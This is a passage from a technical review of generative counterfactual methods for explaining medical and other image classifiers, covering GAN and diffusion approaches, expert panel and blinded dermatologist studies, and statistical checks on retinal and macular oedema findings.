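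Their method produces concept traversals, series of images in which one concept grows stronger and the classifier's output changes with it. The generator has *K* controls, which the researchers compare to knobs. Given an image *x*, a knob *k* and a target probability α, it must alter the image so that the classifier gives it the probability α. Other parts of the training keep the images realistic and ensure that turning a knob back restores the original.

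All *K* knobs could still end up doing the same thing. A further network, the disentangler *R*, therefore receives two images and guesses which knob turned one into the other. Its loss is

$$L_r = CE\bigl(e_k, R(x,\bar{x}_k)\bigr) + CE\bigl(e_k, R(\bar{x}_k,\tilde{x}_k)\bigr)$$

where *x̄_k* is the image after someone turns knob *k*, *x̃_k* is the image after they turn it back, *e_k* is the correct answer, and *CE* (cross-entropy) is a penalty for wrong guesses. The generator and the disentangler train together to reduce this penalty. If two knobs have similar effects, the disentangler confuses them and the penalty rises, so the generator learns to make them differ. Nobody has to label any concepts.

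Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on computer-generated shapes, more than 2,600 artificial images of skin lesions, and CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They report that it was the only method they compared that did well on all their criteria, which included distinctness, realism and influence on the classifier. The artificial images are a useful test because the researchers know exactly which factors went into them, but none of the three collections contains real medical images.

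The design has two possible weaknesses for finding unnamed signs. First, each knob has to be able to move the classifier's output all the way to the target by itself, so a sign that contributes only a little to the decision may never get its own knob, or may share one with stronger signs. StylEx, by contrast, can show weak attributes together. In one of its examples, three small changes to a leaf flipped the decision only in combination. Second, a network has to be able to tell the knobs apart, and it could do so using faint patterns that people can't see.

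### Diffusion models and noisy images

Diffusion models generally produce better images than GANs and are easier to train. To make a counterfactual with one, researchers add noise to the original image until some of its detail is gone, then remove the noise step by step while steering towards the other class. In the standard approach, classifier guidance, the classifier does the steering:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

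Here *x_t* is the partly noisy image at step *t*, *ε_θ* is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in it, and *p(y | x_t)* is the classifier's probability for the wanted class *y*. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of the change to the image that would raise that probability fastest, and the factor in front of it depends on the noise level at that step. Subtracting the product of the two from the noise estimate moves the image in that direction at the next step.

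The original classifier's gradient may be meaningless at *x_t*, a noisy image unlike anything the classifier saw in training. A second classifier trained on noisy images could steer the generation instead, but the counterfactual might then explain that classifier rather than the original.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe several ways round this. One method, DiME, estimates the clean image at every step and passes that estimate to the classifier. It works with an ordinary classifier but takes around 1,800 steps for each counterfactual. Fast-DiME, a later version, needs fewer gradient calculations.

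Another method, DVCE, uses a second classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. If the gradients of the two classifiers point in very different directions, DVCE turns the gradient of the classifier under study towards that of the second classifier. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that the second classifier can then account for most of the change, while viewers believe they are learning about the original one. This is a serious problem if the change has no name, because nobody can check it against what they know of the disease.

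Luu and colleagues don't use the helper. They use a heatmap to find the region that matters most for the original decision and keep the rest of the image fixed. The diffusion model redraws the region, the classifier evaluates the finished image, and the classifier's gradient adjusts the code for the next attempt. The classifier therefore never has to process a noisy image. However, a change that affects the whole photograph, such as a slight loss of sharpness, would be hard to show this way. The diffusion model also receives a text description of the wanted class, so part of what appears may come from what that model has learned about, say, Persian cats, rather than from the classifier. The method produces a single altered image, in which several attributes may have changed together.

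### Concepts fixed in advance

C-VCE, published by Oueslati and colleagues in July 2026, builds a list of named concepts into the diffusion model itself, using CelebA's labels, such as "smiling" and "young". At each step, the model predicts which concepts are present in the noisy image. To make a counterfactual, a user switches one concept on or off, and the model removes the noise to match the new list. An outside classifier still marks the region that may change, but it receives only estimates of the clean image, so it doesn't have to steer the process using noisy ones.

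When adding a smile, C-VCE produced the wanted classification in 97.9 per cent of cases, against 99.8 per cent for L-DVCE, a variant of DVCE that works in a latent space. C-VCE's images stayed closer to the originals, with an average pixel difference of 0.0156 compared with 0.0227, and fewer were so distorted that face-detection software failed to find a face (2.4 against 3.8 per cent).

The user chooses the concept in a C-VCE counterfactual by name, so nobody has to interpret what the counterfactual shows. But like TCAV, C-VCE cannot reveal a concept that is missing from the list. StylEx coordinates have no names, so someone has to interpret each one, though one of them may represent a new concept.

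Even switching a single named attribute can change others. When Oueslati and colleagues switched a face from female to male, C-VCE left long hair alone but removed make-up, because the training photographs include men with long hair and make-up is closely tied to women. When they tried to add beards to women, C-VCE succeeded in only 1.3 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for L-DVCE. They regard this as an advantage, since such faces are rare in the data and the beards L-DVCE added looked pasted on. But someone who wants to know whether a classifier treats a beard as proof that a person is male needs images of women with beards.

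### When the organ changes shape

A generator can also change too much of the image. Rossi, Lopez and Comminiello (2024), in *TACE*, applied StylEx to mammograms and brain scans and found that it often altered the shape and orientation of the whole organ. They argue that such large changes make the images unreliable as counterfactuals.

Their own method, TACE, uses BlobGAN, a generator that composes an image from a set of blobs, here 20. Each blob has values for its position and shape, and others for its appearance. TACE first finds the blobs that reproduce the scan, then adjusts them to change the classifier's decision. It identifies the blob that changed most and restricts the final edit to that blob and those overlapping it, so the rest of the organ stays as it was. Apart from this restriction, the procedure largely follows OCTET, a method designed for street scenes.

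On brain scans, TACE flipped the decision in 84.5 per cent of cases and StylEx in 42.7 per cent. On mammograms, the figures were 82.7 and 74.7 per cent. TACE took 2.5 hours to generate 250 counterfactuals, compared with 30.5 hours for StylEx. OCTET flipped even more decisions, 94.7 per cent on brain scans and 99.3 per cent on mammograms, but its images differed more from the originals. In one mammogram, the tumour it added covered nearly the whole breast.

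The comparison may be unfair to StylEx, because StyleGAN models need a lot of data. Rossi and colleagues trained on about 5,400 brain scans and 2,100 mammograms, whereas each of the medical datasets that Lang and colleagues used contained more than 100,000 images. Rossi and colleagues also report no assessment by clinicians.

Keeping the organ fixed makes sense for a tumour, which occupies a limited area, but in other diseases the shape of the organ is the sign. For abnormal chest X-rays, one attribute that Lang and colleagues found was an enlarged left ventricle, which a method that preserves the heart's outline could not have shown. If StylEx reshapes an organ, restoring the original outline and rerunning the classifier would show whether the new shape was an artefact.

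## Asking experts to describe each change

Once a generator can alter one attribute at a time, someone has to look at each change and say what it is. Lang and colleagues had a panel of experts do this for eight classifiers, using the same procedure each time. Three classifiers used photographs of the outer eye to predict cataract, low haemoglobin or high HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Three used photographs of the retina to predict smoking, high blood pressure or sex. The other two used chest X-rays to predict whether the image was abnormal or whether the patient identified as Black.

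Clinicians can recognise cataracts and abnormal X-rays by eye, so these two tasks tested whether the method would find signs experts already knew. Clinicians don't normally make the other predictions from such images, so the method was more likely to find unfamiliar signs in those tasks.

### How the panel worked

The automatic search produced 42 attributes across the eight classifiers, more than the panel had time to discuss. One expert in each field therefore chose which to put forward, based on whether the change was clear, whether it repeated another attribute and whether it looked physiologically plausible. The panel reviewed 15 attributes in detail.

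Seven people reviewed the X-rays: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in human–computer interaction and a scientist with experience across several medical fields. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. Lang and colleagues first explained the method using a classifier for cats and dogs, and their examples included some subtle changes that were hard to interpret. They then presented the medical attributes one at a time. For each attribute, the panel saw five animated images of the attribute changing, along with the classifier's changing prediction and some background on the images' source.

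The clinicians described the change first. The social scientists then added their views, with the clinicians' notes available to them. Then everyone read all the notes, searched the literature in their own field and met to discuss each attribute. They did not have to agree, though they usually did. When several explanations remained plausible, they recorded all of them.

The panel had to work out what changes in the image and why that might help the classifier. For the second question, members received prompts about possible causes, from public policy and neighbourhoods to the layout of hospital rooms and the habits of individual patients. The discussion could also make the description more precise. The engineers called one change "eye makeup", and the panel narrowed this to the thickness and density of black eyeliner. The narrower label is easier to test. For example, the social scientists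 suggested checking whether the attribute behaves differently for people with darker skin or other colours of eyeliner.

### What the panel found

The table sorts the fifteen attributes by outcome, though some could fit under more than one heading.

| Outcome | Change in the image | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Known sign | Spokes in the lens reaching from the edge to the centre | Cataract more likely |
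| Known sign | Dimmer red reflection from the retina | Cataract more likely |
| Known sign | Fainter vessels in the conjunctiva, the membrane over the white of the eye | Low haemoglobin more likely |
| Known sign | Narrower small arteries in the retina | High blood pressure more likely |
| Known sign | Wider veins in the retina | Smoker more likely |
| Known sign | Enlarged left ventricle | Abnormal X-ray more likely |
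| Known sign | Wider middle section of the chest, or a prominent aorta | Abnormal X-ray more likely |
| Likely confounder | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin more likely |
| Likely confounder | Darker X-ray | Abnormal X-ray more likely |
| Likely confounder | Larger upper lungs | Black patient less likely |
| Likely confounder | Collarbones higher relative to the lungs | Black patient less likely |
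| Cause unclear | Bones stand out more | Black patient more likely |
| Unexpected direction | Thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris | High HbA1c less likely |
| Unexpected direction | More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina | Male more likely |
| Possible new sign | Paler eyelid margin | High HbA1c more likely |

Seven of the fifteen are known signs. Some, such as the spokes in the lens, are part of how clinicians define the condition. Others are more impressive because they played no part in the training labels. For example, the smoking labels came from participants' own reports, yet the classifier came to rely on wide retinal veins, which earlier research had linked to smoking. The share of known signs among all 42 attributes may be much lower, because the experts who chose the fifteen favoured clear and plausible changes, and known signs tend to be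 both.

One likely confounder was the darkness of the X-ray, as darker images received a higher predicted probability of abnormality. Lang and colleagues label this inconsistently, as "underexposure" in the abstract, "over-exposure" in the results and "low exposure" in the discussion. More exposure makes a conventional X-ray darker but an ordinary photograph brighter, which may explain the confusion. "Darker image" would have been a safer label because it only describes what the panel saw.

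The panel explained that hospitals often X-ray very sick patients in bed with portable machines, and that these images vary more in exposure. It suggested looking separately at X-rays of sitting and standing patients to see whether the association remained.

Higher collarbones made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because collarbones usually appear higher on portable X-rays and Black patients in the United States have higher rates of hospitalisation. In the dataset, however, 75.9 per cent of the images of white patients used the front-to-back view typical of portable machines, compared with 68.9 per cent of those of Black patients, which may explain the result. The panel also considered curvature of the upper spine, but this too predicted the wrong direction. Lang and colleagues conclude that the attribute needs further investigation.

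The medical experts did not at first know whether corneal arcus raised or lowered the prediction. They reasoned that arcus comes with age and that diabetes control probably worsens with age, so a thicker ring should go with a higher HbA1c, but the classifier associated it with a lower one. Researchers who knew the dataset then pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained would therefore be unusually healthy. Plots of HbA1c and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

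Lang and colleagues report that more visible choroidal vessels made "male" more likely, which they describe as the opposite of what earlier research suggested. They suspect that men and women in the dataset differ in short-sightedness or retinal pigmentation. But in the abstract they present sex differences in the retina as "previously unknown", and in the discussion they write that heavier pigmentation makes "female" more likely and that this "adds to the evidence" of sex differences in the choroid. These passages may well describe the same attribute, since pigment hides the vessels beneath it. If so, they describe one change as contradicting earlier work, as new and as confirming earlier work.

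The paler eyelid margin is the best candidate for a new sign. The panel suggested that it might reflect disease of the meibomian glands, which release oil at the edge of the eyelid and are more often diseased in people with diabetes. But all the patients in this dataset already had diabetes, so the explanation holds only if the gland disease becomes more common or more severe as blood sugar rises. Lang and colleagues mention such a link and say its mechanism is not well understood. The panel also listed medication, irritants, hygiene and makeup as possible causes. The classifier was the weakest of the eight, and the researchers warn against using the pallor alone for screening.

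None of the fifteen is a change that experts could see but not describe, and the selection procedure makes it hard to guess how many such cases there were. Of the 27 attributes left out, some probably duplicated others, some looked implausible and some were unclear. A supplementary file gives expert descriptions for the full list, but the paper does not report how many attributes lacked a clear description.

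The selection criteria also make discovery harder, because a sign of disease can be left out for looking unclear or implausible. An unfamiliar sign is likely to look unclear to someone who has no term for it, and implausible to someone who knows of no mechanism that could produce it.

### Explanations that fit any result

A panel that knows what a classifier predicts can find an explanation for almost any change. Most features of an eye or a chest vary with age, sex, income, medication or equipment, and each of these is related to many diseases. When bones stood out more on the X-rays of patients predicted to be Black, the scientist on the panel wondered about anatomy or posture, the radiologist suggested bone density, and the social scientists added that nutrition and environment can affect it. Each suggestion is reasonable, but the animations can't show which is right.

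The clearest warning comes from corneal arcus, where the experts had a good explanation for the effect they expected and, after seeing the opposite result, a good explanation for that too. The second explanation was better supported because they checked it against the data. But if the classifier had associated a thicker ring with a higher HbA1c, they would probably have accepted the first explanation and never looked at how the screening programme selected its patients.

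The procedure also makes it hard to tell how much the panel's agreement reflects what each member saw in the images. The social scientists read the clinicians' notes before writing their own, and everyone read all the notes before the discussion. An engineer who has read a radiologist's note that an image shows an enlarged left ventricle is unlikely to see anything else. Two ophthalmologists reviewed the eye images, so the researchers could have compared their descriptions before either had read the other's, but they report no such comparison.

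Lang and colleagues offer the panel's explanations as hypotheses and state that their method was not designed to establish causes. The discussion was a good source of hypotheses because the social scientists kept the panel from treating every difference between racial groups as biological, and several explanations came with a proposed test. But later readers may remember a plausible explanation as a finding.

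### A blinded audit of skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) took more precautions in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from academic research, two came from smartphone apps, and the fifth was a smaller version of the winning entry in a public competition.

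For each photograph, a generator created one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Dermatologists compared these two versions with each other. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions are blurred, so the blur does not look like part of the explanation. The researchers also modified an existing training method to discourage changes that don't affect the classifier. Unlike in StylEx, the two images could still differ in several attributes at once.

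Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first removed pairs with obvious artefacts. To compare the five classifiers on the same photographs, the researchers kept only photographs whose counterfactuals passed the checks for every classifier. This left 92 ordinary photographs, and they chose 100 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Both dermatologists independently assessed the resulting 960 pairs, five per photograph. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take one person about 24 hours.

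The dermatologists did not know which image the classifier considered malignant or which classifier a pair came from. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like a melanoma, then listed the attributes that differed and the direction of each difference. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one entry in a list. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from this list or add a new description.

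Darker lesion pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. They also noted differences that have little to do with the lesion, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour of the whole photograph. In 42 per cent of the dermatoscope pairs for the competition classifier, they recorded a pinker background in one image.

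DeGrave and colleagues tested this last description by digitally shifting the colours of all 20,260 of their dermatoscope images and running the classifiers again. DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, rated pinker images as more benign, and Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant, which matched the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. The researchers could not test most of the other attributes this way because no technique can reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network to a lesion without altering anything else.

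Blinding prevented the dermatologists from fitting their descriptions to the classifier's answer. However, they knew the task was to recognise melanoma, and may have looked hardest for the signs they use themselves. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have hidden patterns peculiar to the classifiers. The dermatologists could enter any attribute they "noticed and could describe". They could also mark a pair as impossible to assess because of artefacts, which removed 4 per cent of the images. The researchers do not mention an option for changes that someone could see but not describe, so this study gives no count of unnamed changes either.

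A classifier may react strongly to a change so faint that the dermatologists rarely notice it, and that attribute would then have a low frequency and rank low on the list. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, the version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023, presents the method as a general framework for auditing models, and this limitation would apply wherever people have to spot the differences.

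### Measuring agreement

DeGrave and colleagues used a standard score for agreement, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and *p_e* is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each answer. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative score means less than chance.

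The correction can be large. Suppose two ophthalmologists look at 100 counterfactual pairs and record whether the vessels have widened. Each answers "yes" for 80 pairs, and they give the same answer for 74. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 80 per cent of the pairs would agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is only (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

DeGrave and colleagues used kappa to measure how well each dermatologist agreed with each classifier on which image looked more malignant. Most classifiers agreed with the dermatologists. The exception was ModelDerm, the other academic classifier, whose kappa was below zero on dermatoscope images, which were absent from its training data. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, although other classifiers were more accurate.

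They did not report kappa between the two dermatologists for the attributes, which is the figure that matters most for naming. The published frequencies are averages over both dermatologists. If one saw a pinker background in 80 per cent of pairs and the other in none, the average would be 40 per cent, the same as if both had seen it in the same 40 per cent.

Other kinds of user study don't fill this gap. In a study by Mertes and colleagues, people without medical training found counterfactual X-rays more satisfying and trustworthy than heatmaps. But two satisfied viewers may have seen different changes in the same pair of images. The naming test in *Explaining in Style* did compare people's descriptions, but only for faces, cats and dogs.

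### Describing before explaining

The weaknesses of both studies suggest that experts should describe each change alone, before they know what the classifier predicts. An ophthalmologist will recognise an eye, but doesn't need to know that the classifier predicts HbA1c. The form should include the answer "I can see a change but can't describe it", so that researchers can count these cases. Clinicians often notice more when they know what they are looking for, so a second round with the task revealed would be worthwhile. Comparing the two rounds would show how much knowing the task influenced the descriptions.

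Experts should also predict the direction of each effect before seeing it. Lang and colleagues describe hiding the direction for only one attribute, corneal arcus, and the experts' prediction was wrong. Predictions for all fifteen attributes would have been informative, since someone guessing at random gets twelve or more right less than 2 per cent of the time. A wrong prediction doesn't mean that the attribute is unreal, but any explanation devised afterwards needs separate evidence.

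High agreement shows that people see the same change, but the label they share can still be unfaithful, so researchers also have to test whether the classifier uses what the label describes.

To help judge how much weight the panel's explanations deserve, researchers could mix decoys in with the real attributes. The decoys could be animations of some of the thousands of StylEx coordinates that barely affect the classifier. If the panel explained the decoys just as readily, a convincing explanation would be little evidence that an attribute matters to the classifier. Neither Lang and colleagues nor DeGrave and colleagues report trying this.

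## Turning an unnamed change into a measurement

Researchers can measure a change they have no name for. If a change makes some region of the image brighter, they can record that region's brightness in real images and check whether it helps predict the diagnosis. Other groups can then repeat the measurement on their own images, which they could not do with a vague description.

In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) turned an unnamed change into a measurement for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that is a common cause of sight loss in people with diabetes.

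### Two sets of labels for the same photographs

Doctors diagnose macular oedema with optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the thickness of the retina. Screening programmes usually have only a flat colour photograph, so graders look for hard exudates, yellow fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that this method is unreliable. In one study, only 42 per cent of patients with hard exudates had oedema on a scan. In another, a third of the eyes with oedema on a scan showed no exudates or similar signs in the photograph.

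Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok, using scans to label them. They counted an eye as having oedema if the centre of its retina was at least 250 micrometres thick. On 1,033 other photographs, the network detected 85 per cent of the eyes with oedema and correctly identified 80 per cent of those without it. Three retinal specialists using the same photographs detected 82 to 85 per cent of the eyes with oedema, but correctly identified only 45 to 50 per cent of those without it.

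Narayanaswamy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, wanted to know what the specialists were missing. The same type of network reached an AUC of 0.74 when trained on labels from people grading the photographs, and 0.85 when trained on labels from scans. The photographs were identical, so the improvement had to come from something in them that the graders' labels did not capture.

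Both groups first narrowed down where the unnamed change was by training networks on circular crops. The fovea is the small pit at the centre of the retina, and the optic disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Varadarajan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.75 for a crop extending a quarter of the optic disc's diameter around the fovea. With one full diameter, the AUC rose above 0.85, about the same as for the whole photograph. Crops around the optic disc had to extend two and a half diameters to exceed 0.8. Heatmaps also highlighted the fovea for the network trained with scan labels, while they highlighted the exudates for the other network. But neither method could show what was different about the fovea.

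### A translator that copies most of the image

To find out, Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, the design behind GANterfactual, with *F* removing oedema from a photograph and *G* adding it. The training reduces

$$L_{total}=L_{GAN}(F)+L_{GAN}(G)+\lambda L_{cycle}$$

$$L_{cycle}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(F(x))-x\|_1+\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\|F(G(y))-y\|_1$$

Here *x* is a photograph with oedema and *y* is one without. 𝔼 is an average over photographs, and the double bars are the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The two *L_GAN* terms are the usual adversarial losses from training against a discriminator, and λ sets the weight of the cycle term, which penalises failure to restore the original photograph.

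The researchers modified the generators in two ways to preserve fine detail. They built each one as a residual network, which computes a correction and adds it to the input. They also connected the input directly to the output through a 1×1 convolution, which computes each output pixel from the input pixel at the same position. Both changes make it easy for the generators to copy the parts of a photograph that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. The generators quickly learned to reproduce the input, then learned to add the subtle differences between the classes with further training.

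### Applying the translation four times

Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested the translations with a separate classifier, *M*, trained on the same photographs. They kept *M* out of the CycleGAN's training because translation networks can hide information in the images they produce.

If *M* has an AUC of 0.85 on the original photographs, a perfect translation should lower it to 0.15. The AUC is the probability that *M* gives a higher score to a random photograph with oedema than to a random one without. A perfect translation swaps the two classes while the original labels stay in place, so every correct ranking becomes incorrect and vice versa, and the AUC becomes 1 − 0.85.

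The researchers then translated the images repeatedly, up to four times, producing *F*(*F*(*x*)) and so on. On 200 photographs, *M*'s AUC fell with each further application. Two changes appeared consistently. As expected, *G* added hard exudates and *F* removed them. *G* also brightened the area around the fovea, while *F* darkened it.

A single application was enough to shift *M*'s output, but people could see the change in brightness only after several, and most easily in an animation. So experts had lacked a description because the change was too faint, and once it was amplified, "brighter" described it well enough. The researchers believe that the darkening accentuates the dip at the fovea, which makes sense anatomically because swelling would make the dip shallower.

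When translation is repeated, the generator works on its own output from the second application onwards, so any small flaw it introduces can grow along with the real signal. An amplified change therefore still has to be checked in untouched photographs.

### Thirty numbers in place of a picture

For this check, Narayanaswamy and colleagues drew ten concentric circles around the fovea and averaged the red, green and blue values inside each, which gave 30 numbers per photograph. They report a spacing of 5 mm, which must be a mistake, because ten such circles would extend well beyond a human eye.

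They then trained two simple classifiers on these numbers: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which weights and adds the inputs, and a small neural network with a single hidden layer. The table gives their AUCs as percentages, along with the AUC of the full image network.

| Input | Linear SVM | Small neural network | Full image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colours around the fovea | 72.4 | 76.3 | – |
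| Presence of hard exudates | 74.1 | 74.1 | – |
| Colours and exudates together | 81.4 | 82.2 | – |
| Cropped photograph | – | – | 84.7 |

The known sign, hard exudates, leaves a gap of 84.7 − 74.1 = 10.6 points. Adding the colours closes 81.4 − 74.1 = 7.3 points of that gap (69 per cent) with the SVM and 8.1 points (76 per cent) with the small neural network. This is a strong result for 30 averages that leave out all shapes and textures.

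However, the percentage depends on which network is used for comparison. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also trained a version of the image network to predict additional information about each patient, and it reached 0.89. Against that network, the gap is 14.9 points, and including the colours in the SVM closes only about half of it.

The average colours may also measure more than the brightening. Exudates are yellow, and the exudate variable records only whether they are present, so the colours could partly reflect how many there are and how close they lie to the fovea. Some of the 7.3 points would then come from describing a known sign in more detail. Repeating the test on photographs without exudates would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

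### A difference between classes is not yet an explanation

Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained the translator separately from *M*, so the translator's changes show how photographs with and without oedema differ, and *M* may use only some of those differences. The fall in *M*'s AUC shows that the changes together affect its output. But the translator altered both the exudates and the fovea, so the exudates alone might account for the fall.

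The colour measurements do not settle this either. They show that the colours predict oedema, but two classifiers can reach similar AUCs by using different signs. A more direct test would be to brighten only the fovea in real photographs, which would need no generator, and run *M* on the results, much as DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of skin images.

### Many candidate measurements

The colours around the fovea gave researchers a single idea to test. Other explanations suggest many measurements, and testing more of them makes it more likely that one will seem to work by chance.

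This problem arises when researchers try to find out how networks recognise a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, something ophthalmologists can't do. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 84,743 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They noted that clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas.

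In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences. They published a revised version later that year as *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained and tested their classifiers on 4,746 photographs. The classifier they examined reached an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another.

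Their ideas came from heatmaps and from photographs that an algorithm had altered, pixel by pixel, to increase the classifier's output for "male" or "female". This resembles a search for counterfactuals, but without a generator to keep the images realistic. The "male" versions acquired tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, a sharper optic disc and a dark ring around the disc. (Lang and colleagues' panel had also discussed more visible vessels in men, but in the layer behind the retina.)

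Delavari and colleagues turned these impressions into 14 measurements. For the ring, they adjusted every photograph to the same overall brightness, then averaged the brightness from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times the disc's radius. For the vessels, a second network marked every vessel pixel, and software reduced the marked pixels to lines. They then counted the branches and the nodes, the points where branches meet or end. They divided the area of the optic disc by the squared distance between the disc and the fovea so that differences in the camera's field of view would not distort the measurement.

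### Why they tested twice

With a significance threshold of 0.05, each measurement that does not differ between the sexes has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to differ. For 14 such measurements, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent.

Delavari and colleagues therefore kept 500 photographs out of the classifier's development. They used 100 to draw up a shortlist, without correcting for the number of tests, then retested the shortlist on the other 400. In the retest, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which adjusts the p-values to limit the expected share of false findings among those accepted. A difference that arose by chance in the first 100 photographs would rarely pass the second test, because that test used different photographs.

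The effect size in the table is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

| Measurement | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Adjusted p-value | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel nodes | 0.981 | 0.299 | 0.014 | Yes, more in men |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.073 | 0.272 | 0.016 | Yes, more in men |
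| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.349 | 0.243 | 0.023 | Yes, darker in men |
| Total length of vessels | 0.787 | 0.206 | 0.045 | Yes, longer in men |
| Area covered by vessels, upper outer quarter | 0.606 | 0.194 | 0.048 | Yes, larger in men |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.712 | 0.119 | 0.177 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, lower outer quarter | 0.513 | 0.049 | 0.404 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.554 | 0.021 | 0.416 | No |
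| Area covered by vessels, whole photograph | 0.590 | 0.007 | 0.416 | No |

Every effect shrank at the second stage. This is expected, because chance variations are large in a small sample, and the shortlist tends to include measurements that chance has exaggerated. If the researchers had stopped after 100 photographs, they would have reported a clear sex difference in overall vessel coverage, which almost disappeared in the next 400.

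The small first sample can also miss real differences. With 50 men's and 50 women's photographs, a true effect of 0.25 would make the shortlist only about a third of the time. Delavari and colleagues deliberately chose a small sample so that only the largest effects would pass, but an unnamed sign may well have a small effect.

### How firm the five results are

Two details weaken the results. Delavari and colleagues write that nine measurements passed the first stage, but their table shows ten p-values below 0.05, and they did not retest the tenth, vessel coverage near the fovea. The tests also treat the 400 photographs as independent, although they came from only 297 people, which makes the p-values too small.

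The published p-values also match one-sided tests, which count a difference in only one direction. Using one-sided tests is defensible because the hypotheses specified a direction beforehand. But with two-sided tests at both stages, only the numbers of nodes and branches would have passed, and these two measure nearly the same thing.

The researchers also checked whether mild abnormalities around the optic disc could explain the dark ring. When they excluded the affected photographs, the effect fell from 0.243 to 0.196 and the p-value rose to 0.053. They attribute the higher p-value to the smaller sample, which is plausible, though the effect also fell by about a fifth.

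Even the strongest confirmed difference is small. With an effect size of 0.299, a man's retina would have more vessel nodes than a woman's in roughly 58 of 100 random pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the classifier combines several small differences. But unlike Narayanaswamy and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on colours, they did not train one on the five measurements, so it is unclear how much of the network's performance these measurements account for.

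The list of five confirmed measurements seems incomplete. None of them concerns the fovea, but Korot and colleagues' results suggest that their classifier relied partly on it. In a separate set of photographs, the classifier was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease at the fovea.

The classifier studied by Delavari and colleagues may not use the differences they found. They argue that it must, because the ideas came from the classifier and not from anatomy. But someone who sees extra tubes in an altered image and then counts vessel branches is guessing what the tubes represent. The count may differ between the sexes even if the classifier responds to something else, such as the vessels' thickness or contrast.

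Testing on new photographs guards against chance but not against confounders. If the men and women at one hospital differ in some other way, the same misleading difference will appear in both the original and the new photographs. The men and women in this study were similar in age, but the records did not include ethnicity. For a later study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) selected 2,967 photographs so that the male and female groups matched in age, ethnicity, disease severity and other factors.

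### A texture in maps of brain activity

Amplification can also expose a pattern that probably has no medical meaning. *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer* (Matsui, Taki and colleagues, 2022) studied a classifier that uses a flattened map of a person's brain activity to predict which of seven tasks they were doing, such as gambling or processing language. The classifier was right about 92 per cent of the time.

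Their generator adapts StarGAN, a design in which one network translates between many classes. Unlike Narayanaswamy and colleagues, they included the classifier in the generator's training, which reduces

$$L_G=L_{wass}+\lambda_{cls}L_{cls}+\lambda_{rec}L_{rec}+\lambda_{cnn}L_{cnn}$$

The first term rewards realistic maps. *L_cls* penalises maps that the discriminator does not assign to the target task, and *L_rec* penalises failure to restore the original when the map is translated back. They added the last term, *L_cnn*, which penalises maps that the classifier under study does not assign to the target task.

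The counterfactuals changed the classifier's decision to the target task for 476 of 478 maps that it had classified correctly. Adding the average difference between the two tasks to each map changed the decision for only four, so the generator was doing something more specific than adding the typical activity for the new task.

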